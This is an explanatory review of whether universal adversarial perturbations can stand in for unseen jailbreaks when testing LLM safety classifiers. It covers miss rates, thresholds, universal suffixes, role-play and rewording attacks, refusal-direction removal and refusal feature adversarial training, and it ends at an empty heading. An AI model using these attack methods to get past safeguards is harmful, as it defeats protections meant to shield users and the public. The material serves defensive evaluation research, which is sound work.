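# Universal adversarial perturbations as stand-ins for unseen jailbreaks when testing safety classifiers

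## Safety classifiers and the attacks they have not seen

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail, guard model or safety filter, is a model that labels text as harmful or allowed. Companies place these classifiers around large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to block a request for help with, for example, a chemical weapon before it reaches the model, or to block the answer before it reaches the user. Some users try to get past the classifiers with specially written inputs called jailbreaks. New jailbreaks keep appearing, so developers have to build and test a classifier with attacks that differ from those it will face in use. One proposed remedy is to generate attacks by computer, especially universal adversarial perturbations, and use them as stand-ins for future attacks. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change, found by optimisation,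 that causes errors on many different inputs.

### Where the classifier sits

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of published guardrails, sorts classifiers by whether they act before, during or after the language model's processing. A classifier that acts beforehand reads only the prompt, and if it blocks the prompt, the model doesn't have to generate an answer. One that acts afterwards reads the response. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the AI company Anthropic that has both. Its output classifier scores the response token by token (a word or a piece of one) and cuts the text off as soon as the score passes a limit.

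Attackers sometimes get a model to replace the names of chemicals with harmless words, so the response can look innocent when read alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore gave a single classifier the whole exchange, so that it reads each piece of the response alongside the prompt.

The remaining option is a probe, a small classifier that works on the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a text. The model computes these anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed nearly as well as full language models used as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When a language model handled the 8%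 of prompts on which the probe was unsure, the combination had a lower error than either alone, though the error bars were wide.

### Score and threshold

Nearly all these classifiers produce a score s(x) for a text x and block the text when the score exceeds a threshold τ. Two error rates follow:

miss rate = probability that s(x) ≤ τ, when x is an attack

false-positive rate = probability that s(x) > τ, when x is harmless

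Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on the first month of a ten-month collection of jailbreaks and ordinary chatbot requests. The detector missed 2% of attacks when the threshold was set to block 1% of harmless requests, and about 4% when it was set to block 0.1%.

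The second setting looks better when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million harmless prompts and a hundred attacks a day. The first setting blocks 10,000 harmless prompts to catch 98 attacks, while the second blocks 1,000 to catch 96. Kramár and colleagues account for this imbalance by choosing the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates. The false-positive rate on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, and the miss rate has a weight of 5. The false-positive rate on harmless questions about computer security, which resemble attacks, has a weight of only 2.

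When the feared harm is large enough, developers lean toward blocking more harmless requests. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic widened what it calls the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway. A company spokesperson also told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers against new threats.

A miss rate is nearly useless without a false-positive rate. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six filters on 417 plainly harmful prompts and 417 harmless ones on matching topics. PromptGuard blocked every prompt, harmful and harmless. LlamaGuard blocked 96% of the harmful prompts and 6% of the harmless ones, so it is a much better filter despite its higher miss rate.

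### The model's own refusals

Before release, developers also train the language model itself to refuse harmful requests, so a successful attack has to get past both the guardrail and this training. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the share of attacks that pass the guardrail from the share that both pass it and draw a harmful answer from the model.

Xin and colleagues point out that earlier jailbreak evaluations tested the model without its filters, and their own results show how misleading that can be. Against Mistral-7B, a small open model with no filter in front of it, an attack that tunes its prompt to the target succeeded 99% of the time, while one that hides the request in a programming task succeeded 42% of the time. The six filters were much better at stopping the first attack, letting through an average of 4% of its prompts, compared with 31% for the second. These averages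 make the filters look a little better than they should because they include PromptGuard. The results also don't show how the filters would fare against someone who set out to beat them, because most of these attacks targeted only the model.

Conversely, a figure for the whole system can be mistaken for a figure for the classifier alone. Sharma and colleagues report that their guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreaks held out from training. The same model without classifiers refused 14%, so the model itself accounts for some of the refusals.

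### The parts of an attack

An assistant might be trained never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. A user asks who the murderer is, and the assistant refuses. The user then writes a scene in which a retired librarian recites plots from memory, puts the same question into the scene, and gets the name. The scene and question together are a *jailbreak*, an input written to make a model give help it was trained to refuse. The scene is the *exploit*, which another user can reuse to ask about a different novel, and the question is the *payload*.

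An *attack style* is a family of jailbreaks that use the same technique. The librarian prompt is role-play, while putting the same question into a cipher would be another style. Wang and colleagues list handwritten prompts, suffixes optimised by an algorithm, prompts written by a second language model, disguised requests, and conversations that turn harmful over several messages. An *adaptive attacker* changes method in response to the defence, for example by dropping the librarian role once the filter catches it.

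The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that obtain the harmful result, as decided by a stated judge. The judge may be a person, a search for certain words, or another language model. For the novel it could simply check for the murderer's name. Real cases are harder, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain how much the number depends on choices that studies often leave unstated. They treat a measured rate as an estimate of a true success probability α, which has a meaning only once someone has fixed what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker has, and under what conditions the attacker works. An imperfect judge shifts the estimate. If the judge recognises a share t of real successes and wrongly counts a share f of failures, then on average

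measured rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

In one example, two systems both have a true rate of 0.50, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46 because the judge makes a different mix of false positives and false negatives on each system.

The number of tries matters even more. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which a new attack scored 0.89 with 392 tries at each request and an older one scored 0.31 with a single try. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison could not show which attack was better. The choice of judge also affects how much protection a defence appears to add, according to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026).

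Measuring a classifier's miss rate requires only labels on the inputs, so it doesn't need a judge. However, an attack may count as missed even if it would not have elicited a harmful response from the model.

### Built on one distribution, used on another

Both error rates are probabilities over some population of texts. *DARWIN* (2026), which trains a guard model on generated jailbreaks, defines the share of harmful inputs blocked as a probability over a distribution of harmful inputs, and the share of harmless inputs passed as a probability over a distribution of harmless ones. If either distribution changes, the corresponding rate can change even if the classifier stays the same.

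Developers can get good samples of harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, then ran their final system silently on Anthropic's live traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Developers have no equivalent source of attacks, because they can collect only past ones. The *deployment distribution*, the mix of attacks and ordinary requests that the classifier receives in use, includes attacks that nobody has written yet.

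The attacks a classifier faces can diverge from those in its test sample for two reasons. First, the attacks in common use change over time. Piet and colleagues found that a fixed detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months, although they assume that attackers know nothing of the detector. Second, adaptive attackers respond to the classifier itself, so the distribution of their attacks depends on which classifier the developer deploys. A sample that was accurate the day before launch can therefore be out of date soon after.

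In the summer of 2026, after an Amazon report described a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) led with that figure. The miss rate of under 1% applies only to a technique Anthropic already knew about when it trained the classifier, and the miss rate on the next technique is unknown.

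### What proxy attacks are for, and what "represent" means

*Proxy attacks* are attack samples that a developer uses in place of the attacks expected after deployment. They can do three jobs.

Developers use jailbreaks as training data to teach a classifier what attacks look like. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write new jailbreaks from descriptions of known techniques, then trained on them. Developers also use jailbreaks as calibration data to help set the classifier's threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of a low-compute first-stage classifier so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from their own red teaming (deliberate attempts to break the system on the developer's behalf). Finally, developers use jailbreaks as test data to measure the miss rate that they report or use to choose between classifiers. Kramár and colleagues used their jailbreaks only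 for testing, not for training or setting the threshold.

The claim that proxies "represent" future attacks can mean three things. *Coverage* means that the proxies include the attack styles that real attackers use. *Hardness* means that the classifier misses proxies at least as often as it misses real attacks, so its miss rate on the proxies is an upper bound on its miss rate in use. *Ranking* means that whichever classifier does better on the proxies will also do better after deployment.

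A set of test attacks can be good in one way and poor in others. A single perturbation that defeats a classifier nine times out of ten is a very hard test, but it covers only one style of attack. A set of old, easy attacks may rank two classifiers correctly while making both look far safer than they are. A set that defeats every classifier every time gives a true but useless upper bound of 100% on the attack success rate, and it can't rank the classifiers.

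Kramár and colleagues have data on both how classifiers rank and how hard the attacks are. They tested their classifiers on publicly known jailbreaks and on harmful requests that a language model had rewritten as stories, and automatically checked that the model's responses were still harmful. Each classifier kept the same threshold on both sets.

| Classifier tested by Kramár and colleagues | Known jailbreaks missed | Story rewrites missed |
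|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to act as a classifier | 8.74% | 20.65% |
| Attention probe trained on long texts | 3.33% | 35.50% |
| Probe that the study selected for further experiments | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Early probe design found by automated search | 42.28% | 28.07% |

The first three classifiers rank in opposite orders on the two sets, so a developer who picked the best one on known jailbreaks would have picked the worst of the three against stories. Stories are much harder than known jailbreaks for these three classifiers but easier for the fourth, so how hard a set of proxies is depends on the classifier. Training can change that too. A classifier that has learned to detect a perturbation will detect it easily from then on, however well it worked against earlier versions.

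Which property of the proxy attacks matters depends on how they are used. Training mostly needs coverage, since a classifier can hardly learn a style of attack from samples that contain nothing like it. A threshold set on proxies keeps its promised miss rate only if the real attacks are no harder to catch. In testing, a developer choosing between two classifiers needs only for the proxies to rank them as real attacks would, but one publishing a miss rate needs proxies about as hard to catch as the real attacks.

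### Why universal perturbations look attractive

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) describes a universal perturbation as one computed from a set of training examples that also causes errors on inputs outside that set, whereas an ordinary adversarial perturbation is computed for one input. A developer who has a universal perturbation can add it to a thousand harmful requests to produce a thousand attacks with almost no further computation. Human attackers are slow and expensive by comparison. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across their test questions, and received none in an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts.

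Universal perturbations also seem to resemble the jailbreaks that developers fear most. Sharma and colleagues define a *universal jailbreak* as a prompting approach that gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed answers. They worry about non-experts, who would need reliable help with many steps of a long process. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) treats such jailbreaks as a potent kind of universal attack, citing a suffix that makes a model answer any harmful question it would normally refuse. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares universal triggers to master keys that attackers can reuse with little adaptation.

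Reusable exploits are also the ones people share. JailbreakChat, a website that ran from 2023 to 2024, listed exploits with a blank space for the payload and let users vote on them. Piet and colleagues recovered 76 distinct exploits from its archived pages. They argue that an exploit tied to a single payload takes more work to make and cannot be shared, and they believe most jailbreaks in circulation are universal.

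The same study gives a reason for caution about using universal perturbations as stand-ins for unseen jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues left computer-optimised attacks out of their dataset because these are less common in practice, are costly to deploy and require expertise. They also remark that adversarial suffixes differ substantially from the human-written exploits they collected. A universal perturbation and a popular role-play prompt are both reusable, but they may have nothing else in common. A classifier scores the text it receives, or the activations that text produces, and has no information about how many people have used the text before.

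## How a shared perturbation is made and what it measures

Universal perturbations come from research on image classifiers, where an attacker changes pixels instead of words. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single faint pattern that would change a neural network's label for almost any photograph. The pattern v had to satisfy two conditions, where μ is the distribution of natural images:

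size of v ≤ a limit ξ

probability that label(x + v) ≠ label(x) is at least p, when x is drawn from μ

Their algorithm goes through a sample of images one at a time, skipping any image whose label the current pattern already changes. For each of the others, it computes the smallest extra change that moves the image across the decision boundary, the border between inputs that get different labels. It adds this change to the pattern and shrinks the pattern back to the size limit. It repeats passes through the sample until the pattern changes enough labels.

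The patterns worked about as well on new images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fitted them to 10,000 images and tested them on 50,000 others, changing no pixel by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The patterns changed between 78% and 94% of the labels, depending on the network, which was within two percentage points of the rates on the images used for fitting. A pattern fitted to only 500 images still changed over 30% of one network's labels, even though 500 images can't cover all 1,000 of that network's classes.

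A random pattern changed about 10% of labels, while a universal perturbation of the same size changed 85%. To explain the gap, the researchers computed the smallest label-changing perturbation for each of many images and found that these perturbations pointed in a small set of related directions. The decision boundary has a similar orientation near very different images, so a single perturbation can move many of them across it.

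One network also has many universal perturbations. Five runs that differed only in the order of the images produced five patterns with almost no similarity. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then trained a network on a pool of ten patterns and computed a new one against the retrained network. The new pattern still changed 76% of labels, down from 94% before retraining, and further rounds of training brought no improvement. Training on ten patterns therefore gave only limited protection against a new one, even though the same algorithm produced them all under the same size limit.

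### Universal risk and per-input risk

*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) defined the quantities that shared perturbations measure. Let A be a set of allowed changes, such as every pixel pattern under a size limit. A could also contain strings to append to a prompt, or changes to a model's activations. Let e(x + v) be the classifier's loss on input x after change v. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 if the classifier gets the label wrong and 0 if the label is right, so an average loss is an error rate.

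universal risk = maximum over v in A of [average over x of e(x + v)]

per-input risk = average over x of [maximum over v in A of e(x + v)]

The universal risk is the largest average loss over the data distribution that any single allowed change can cause. The per-input risk, which Mummadi and colleagues call adversarial risk, uses the worst allowed change for each input. For a safety classifier tested on harmful prompts, both are miss rates under attack.

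Mummadi and colleagues argue that the per-input setting favours the attacker too much, because it gives the attacker advance knowledge of each input. A sticker on a camera lens, for example, has to work on scenes its maker has never seen. This argument is weaker for chatbots, because someone who writes a jailbreak usually knows which request it will carry and can adapt the wording to it. The universal setting better describes a user who copies someone else's jailbreak.

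### Shared adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a classifier on inputs that an attack has altered, with their correct labels. To make a classifier resist universal perturbations, a developer would ideally compute the worst one afresh after every update to the classifier. That takes a large sample of inputs each time, and Mummadi and colleagues consider it prohibitively expensive. They fit perturbations to small groups of inputs instead. Each training step goes as follows:

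1. Draw a batch of inputs and split it into groups of equal size.
2. For each group, search for the one allowed change that causes the largest average loss over the group's members.
3. Apply that change to every member of the group.
4. Update the classifier to reduce a weighted sum of its loss on the altered inputs and its loss on the originals.

The next step starts with a new batch and new perturbations. With groups of one, this is ordinary adversarial training.

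The search in step 2 can go wrong because the members of a group pull the shared change in different directions. The usual loss function has no upper limit, so the search may find a change that makes the classifier extremely confident in a wrong label for one image without fooling it on the rest. Mummadi and colleagues therefore capped the loss on each image, so that it stops rising once the classifier gives the correct label a probability below 20%.

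Shared training takes no longer than ordinary adversarial training. One pass through the data took 189 seconds, compared with more than 3,000 for each of two earlier defences that computed universal perturbations in advance. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) describes another shortcut, keeping a single perturbation throughout training and refining it a little at every step. Mummadi and colleagues question whether a perturbation that changes so gradually can keep up with changes in the classifier.

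### Why the risks come in a fixed order

The average loss in step 2, taken over all groups, is the *shared risk*. It lies between the other two:

universal risk ≤ shared risk ≤ per-input risk

Both inequalities hold because the maximum of an average is at most the average of the maxima. When a single change v is applied to the whole batch, it does at most as much damage in each group as the worst change for that group. The average damage from v is therefore at most the shared risk. This is true for every v, including the worst one, which gives the first inequality. The same argument within each group, with each input as its own group, gives the second.

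Four harmful prompts are enough to show the gap. A filter blocks all of them in their original form, and an attacker has three allowed changes:

| | Prompt a | Prompt b | Prompt c | Prompt d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change 1 | missed | missed | blocked | blocked |
| Change 2 | blocked | blocked | missed | blocked |
| Change 3 | blocked | blocked | blocked | missed |

The best single change is change 1, which gets two of the four prompts past the filter, so the universal risk is 50%. If the prompts are grouped as {a, b} and {c, d}, change 1 gets both prompts in one group through, and change 2 or 3 gets one prompt in the other group through. That makes three of the four, so the shared risk is 75%. An attacker who picks a change for each prompt gets all four through, so the per-input risk is 100%.

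The shared risk also depends on how the groups are drawn. With {a, c} and {b, d}, no change works on more than one member of either group, and the shared risk falls to 50%. Larger groups are therefore sure to give a lower or equal risk only if each is a union of smaller groups, as Mummadi and colleagues specify. They also assume that the search finds a change close to the worst one. A search can miss it, and then the measured risks may not follow this order.

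A developer who tests this filter with change 1 will measure a miss rate of 50%. That is only a lower bound on the highest miss rate an attacker could cause with these three changes. To promise that the miss rate won't exceed some value, the developer needs an upper bound.

The figure also does not bound the risk from attacks outside the set. If an attacker rewrites the four prompts as role-play, the filter might miss all of them or none, and either outcome is compatible with every entry in the table. Adding role-play to the set of allowed changes cannot lower the universal risk, so 50% remains a lower bound for an attacker who can use either technique, but not for one who uses only role-play.

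Mummadi and colleagues found a similar separation between two kinds of image attack. They trained a network to label every pixel of a street scene, once with ordinary adversarial training and once with groups of five, and then searched for the smallest perturbation that would make the network output a scene of the attacker's choosing. A larger number means a more robust network:

| Training method | Smallest per-image perturbation found | Smallest universal perturbation found |
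|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 11 | 62.5 |
| Shared adversarial training | 5.9 | 111.7 |

Compared with ordinary adversarial training, shared training nearly doubled resistance to universal perturbations but gave only about half the resistance to perturbations made for one image. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that a perturbation made for one image can erase features of that image, such as the edge of a windowsill, as well as add false ones. A universal perturbation can only add features, because its maker doesn't know what will be in the picture. A network trained against universal perturbations therefore learns to resist added features but has less training against erasure.

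### Universal suffixes in text

Because a faint pattern can't be added to text, researchers use an algorithm to choose a short string, usually gibberish, and append it to the request. A limit on the string's length replaces the limit on pixel values. Most of the measurements are of suffixes that stop a language model from refusing, not suffixes that get past a separate safety classifier. The definitions of risk still apply if a harmful answer from the model replaces the classifier's error, but the results are only indirect evidence about classifiers.

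Suffixes vary widely in how many instructions they work on. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) fitted 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using a single harmful instruction for each. They then tested the suffixes on 741 instructions. Most worked on more than 2% of them, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

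"Universal" is therefore a matter of degree. In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) write J(s) for the probability that suffix s succeeds on a randomly chosen request. The universal risk is then the largest J(s) of any allowed suffix, and testers can't be sure they have found it. Fitting a suffix to more requests doesn't guarantee a higher J(s). Ben-Tov and colleagues compared a suffix fitted to ten instructions at once with ten suffixes fitted to one instruction each. At least one of the ten was more universal than the jointly fitted suffix in all three runs on Qwen2.5, two of three on Llama 3.1, and none on Gemma 2.

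A suffix called "universal" can also fail on many of the requests used to make it. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), a single suffix fitted to 22 requests on Gemma 2 2B succeeded on 10 of them and on 7 of 22 new ones, according to a standard judge of harmful answers. A cruder measure, based on phrases in the reply, gave 21 and 14 successes. With so few requests, the drop from 10 to 7 could be chance, and the choice of judge changed the counts by more than that.

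### What decides whether a suffix carries over

In tests on four open models, similarity of meaning between the question a suffix was made for and the question it was tried on explained at most 5% of the variation in success. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) report these tests in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each model they made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions and tried every suffix on the other 99 questions, a total of 990,000 combinations per model. When their statistical model also allowed for some questions being easier to jailbreak and some suffixes being stronger, it explained between 61% and 79% of the variation. Some suffixes failed on the question they were made for but succeeded on others.

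Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, saw the same thing on Mistral-7B. Suffixes made for cybercrime requests worked on 48% of other cybercrime requests and on 79% of requests in a different category of illegal acts. So a developer can't assume that a universal suffix made from requests about one kind of harm tests only that kind, or tests it well.

The target model makes an even larger difference. Wertheizer and colleagues attacked several models with suffixes fitted to each request, and separately with suffixes made for other requests. They also used an attack called TAP, in which a second language model rewords the request until the target complies. The table gives the attack success rates without any added defence:

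| Target model | Suffix fitted to the request | Suffix made for another request | Rewording by a second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | under 1% | 50% |
| Vicuna-7B | 86% | under 1% | 70% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 42% | 5.3% | 14% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 58% | 58% |

The first and last columns show that a model's risk from suffixes doesn't determine its risk from rewording. Suffixes almost never succeed on Llama-3, but rewording succeeds half the time. On Qwen, suffixes succeed three times as often as rewording. Llama-3 is therefore less vulnerable than Qwen to suffixes but more vulnerable to rewording.

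The middle column shows how loose the lower bound can be. A tester who tried only borrowed suffixes on Vicuna would see almost no successes, although suffixes fitted to each request succeed 86% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the middle column averages over many suffixes and the universal risk depends on the best one. Wertheizer and colleagues conclude that carry-over results from weak safety training and is not a basic property of language models. Vicuna fits this explanation poorly, because it is easy to jailbreak in other ways but borrowed suffixes hardly affect it.

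Measured per-input risk can understate the true risk when the search for perturbations is imperfect, as it was on Mistral. The strongest borrowed suffix worked on 93% of the 29 requests that Wertheizer and colleagues tried it on, while suffixes fitted to each request separately worked on 76% of a different set of 100. If the searches had been perfect and the requests the same, the fitted suffixes would have done at least as well as the borrowed one. Fitting to a single request can lead the search to a string that works only on that request, or not at all.

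### Sampling suffixes from a learned distribution

Some recent work uses a generator to produce many suffixes instead of searching for one strong suffix. Rajput and Subramanyam trained a small model on 1,686 suffixes from earlier attacks to produce similar new ones. They prove that the generator's average J(s) differs from the average J(s) of its training suffixes by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of generated and training suffixes, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of suffixes. The bound covers only how closely the generator imitates its training suffixes. A generator that imitates them perfectly will also lack the kinds of attack they lack, so it can't be expected to produce a role-play scene if the training set contains only gibberish.

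The idea is older than language-model jailbreaks. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the work on images, describes networks trained to generate a distribution of universal patterns. The training objective for one of them includes a term that rewards the network for producing patterns that differ from one another. Such variety would help a developer who wants training data, since the fixed pool of ten patterns gave little protection.

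Sampling also changes which risk a test measures. Rajput and Subramanyam count a request as broken if any of several sampled suffixes works on it. In the four-prompt example, a generator that produced all three changes would score 100% by this rule, although no single change scores above 50%. The more suffixes a tester samples per request, the closer the result comes to the per-input risk.

### Universal perturbations against guard models

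Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, showed that universal perturbations also exist for guard models that read an image together with a text prompt. They altered harmless photographs so that the guard would label a request unsafe whatever the user typed. The errors are false positives rather than missed attacks, but the perturbation must still work with prompts that its maker has not seen.

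Shi and colleagues measured how much strength a perturbation loses on such prompts. They tested each altered photograph with three sets of prompts: those used to fit the perturbation, ten generic questions such as what the image depicts, and ten new requests written for that particular image. The table gives the share of tests in which the guard wrongly raised an alarm, for an existing method that fits the perturbation only to known prompts:

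| Guard model | Prompts used in fitting | Generic questions | New requests about the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-Vision | 96.5% | 62.1% | 68.7% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 84.6% | 55.8% | 62.3% |
| Qwen-Guard | 91.2% | 57.4% | 64.8% |
| ShieldVLM | 88.9% | 54.6% | 62.3% |

The perturbations' success rates fall by 22 to 28 percentage points on new requests, and by more on generic questions. A success rate measured on the prompts used for fitting therefore overstates how universal a perturbation is. In the four-prompt example, a developer who fitted a change to prompts a and b alone would choose change 1 and measure 100%, although its rate over all four prompts is 50%. Shi and colleagues' own method also makes the guard's internal representation of the photograph resemble those of many unsafe images. On Llama-Guard-3-Vision, it reached 98.9% on known prompts and 82.8% on new requests, a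 smaller loss of 16 points.

The perturbations rarely worked on guard models other than the one they were made for. With Shi and colleagues' method, they raised false alarms in 76% to 86% of tests on that guard and in less than 4% on any other. The researchers attribute this to differences between the guards' image encoders, the components that turn a picture into activations. Perturbations transferred much better between the older image classifiers, where patterns made for one network still changed 39% to 74% of labels on the others.

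This is a serious limitation for developers who want to pool their attack samples. A guard model could pass a test built from another guard's perturbations because nobody had fitted them to it. The measurement concerns false alarms on altered images, and perturbations that cause missed attacks in plain text may transfer more readily. A developer can check by fitting new perturbations to the guard under test and comparing its miss rates on the new set and the other guard's set.

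## What different jailbreaks have in common inside a model

One perturbation can stand in for many jailbreaks only if they affect the model in similar ways. A line of gibberish, a story and a polite argument look very different as text, but as jailbreaks they may change the model's activations in the same way. If so, a developer could imitate all of them by making that change directly. Researchers have found evidence both for and against such a common effect. As with the suffix results, most of this evidence comes from language models, not separate safety classifiers.

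### The refusal feature

A language model's activations for each token are a list of several thousand numbers, and every layer of the network adds to that list. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, examined the list at the last token of the prompt, when the model is about to answer or refuse. They averaged these activations over 500 harmful requests and over 500 harmless ones, and subtracted:

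refusal feature r = average activations on harmful requests − average activations on harmless requests

Each layer has its own direction r. Yu and colleagues took the idea from Andy Arditi and colleagues, who had shown that removing this direction from a model's activations stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

To see whether jailbreaks do the same thing as removing the feature, Yu and colleagues ran four kinds of attack on three small open models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The attacks were an optimised suffix, rewording by a second language model, a genetic algorithm that mutates prompts, and a fixed set of templates that people had written and used. They applied each attack to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and kept the cases in which it worked. For each attack they then computed its average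 effect on the activations:

attack shift d = average activations on the attacked requests − average activations on the same requests in plain form

They used cosine similarity to compare d with −r, the reverse of the refusal feature. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For every attack and model, d's similarity to −r was well above that of a control direction, which they made by splitting the same prompts at random.

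To test whether the similarity was only a side effect, they also reran the successful jailbreaks while holding the refusal feature at its average value for plain harmful requests. Attack success fell sharply for all four attacks.

Yu and colleagues found that their models' scores on two general benchmarks barely changed with the refusal feature held in place, so the attacks probably didn't fail just because the models were refusing everything. Strengthening refusal can have that effect. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) got Llama 3 to refuse 100% of harmless instructions by adding a refusal direction at one layer. Yu and colleagues' experiment shows that these attacks need a weakened refusal feature to succeed, but leaves open whether they have other effects on the model.

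### Other signs of a common effect

*JailbreakLens* (He et al., 2024) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from safe ones, then applied seven attack strategies to five models. The successful attacks moved the models' internal representations of harmful prompts towards those of safe prompts. They also strengthened the parts of the network that favour agreement and weakened those that favour refusal.

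Attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words when producing the next one, shows a similar pattern. *Attention Slipping* (2025) found that the model's attention to the harmful request fell as jailbreaks grew more effective. This happened with attacks that used an optimised suffix, a genetic algorithm or a prompt filled with many examples.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) compares disguised harmful requests with versions that a language model rewrote in plain words. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into thousands of separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. When the disguise worked, the features tied to refusal were 73% weaker on Gemma 2 2B and 40% weaker on Llama 3.1 8B than for the plain version. When it failed, they were only 18% and 10% weaker. Much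 the same refusal features appeared for different kinds of harmful request.

If different jailbreaks have a common effect inside the model, a defence against one should also work against others. There is some evidence for this. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) cites earlier work in which a direction extracted from one class of jailbreaks also reduced the success of other classes.

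### Training with the feature removed

If removing the refusal feature does to a model roughly what jailbreaks do, a developer can train against jailbreaks without writing any. Yu and colleagues call their method refusal feature adversarial training, or ReFAT. It works as follows:

1. Every four training steps, recompute the refusal feature from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.
2. At about half of the steps, subtract the feature from the model's activations on the harmful requests. Leave the activations alone at the other steps.
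3. Train the model to refuse the harmful requests either way.
4. Train it to answer harmless requests, with their activations unaltered.

The model has to learn to refuse without its strongest sign that a request is harmful. After training, it runs normally, with nothing removed.

ReFAT needs only about 50% more forward passes (runs of the model on a text) than ordinary refusal training, which uses the same data without step 2. A method that runs a suffix attack during training needs more than 2,500 forward passes per training step. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three automated judges. In the last column, the attacker removes the refusal feature from the model's activations instead of writing a prompt.

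| Model and training | Optimised suffix | Rewording by a second model | Genetic algorithm | Handwritten templates | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, as released | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 53.3% |
| with refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.5% | 7.2% | 50.8% |
| with ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B, as released | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 85.6% |
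| with refusal training | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% | 70.0% |
| with ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B, as released | 61.4% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 26.2% | 92.8% |
| with refusal training | 54.7% | 29.5% | 11.8% | 9.9% | 44.2% |
| with ReFAT | 11.6% | 8.8% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 18.8% |

Models trained with ReFAT resisted every attack better than the released models did, and they lost little general ability. This supports the idea that the attacks have a common effect, since the training included none of the four text attacks.

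Of the four attacks, handwritten templates are the closest to the jailbreaks that people share online, which makes them the most relevant here. Against these templates, ReFAT did no better than ordinary refusal training on Gemma and less than two percentage points better on Llama. Only Mistral improved substantially. The large gains over refusal training were against optimised suffixes and rewording.

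The last column also shows how a stand-in loses value once a developer trains on it. On the released models, removing the feature succeeded more often than any of the four text attacks, so a developer could have used it as a pessimistic stand-in for them. After ReFAT, at least two text attacks succeeded more often than feature removal on both Llama and Mistral. A developer who tested the trained Llama only by removing the feature would measure a 10.4% success rate and miss the 13.3% that optimised suffixes achieve.

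Yu and colleagues make a stronger claim, that removing the feature approximates the worst change an attacker could make to the activations. They compared it with 99 random changes of the same size, and the feature from the last few layers ranked close to the most damaging. This is a weak test because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to any direction that affects refusal, so much more damaging changes could still exist.

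Some suffixes still worked on the trained Llama. Yu and colleagues found that these often made the model answer in another language, such as Italian, or in an informal dialect of English. They suspect this happened because the harmless instructions used to compute the feature were very different in style from these answers, and they suggest computing it from more varied text. If they are right, a simulated attack can also miss jailbreaks because the ordinary requests used to build it are not varied enough. The later *Beyond Surface Alignment* trains on the same principle, and its 2025 experiments also show that jailbreaks reduce similarity to the refusal direction.

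### Jailbreaks that work on similar models

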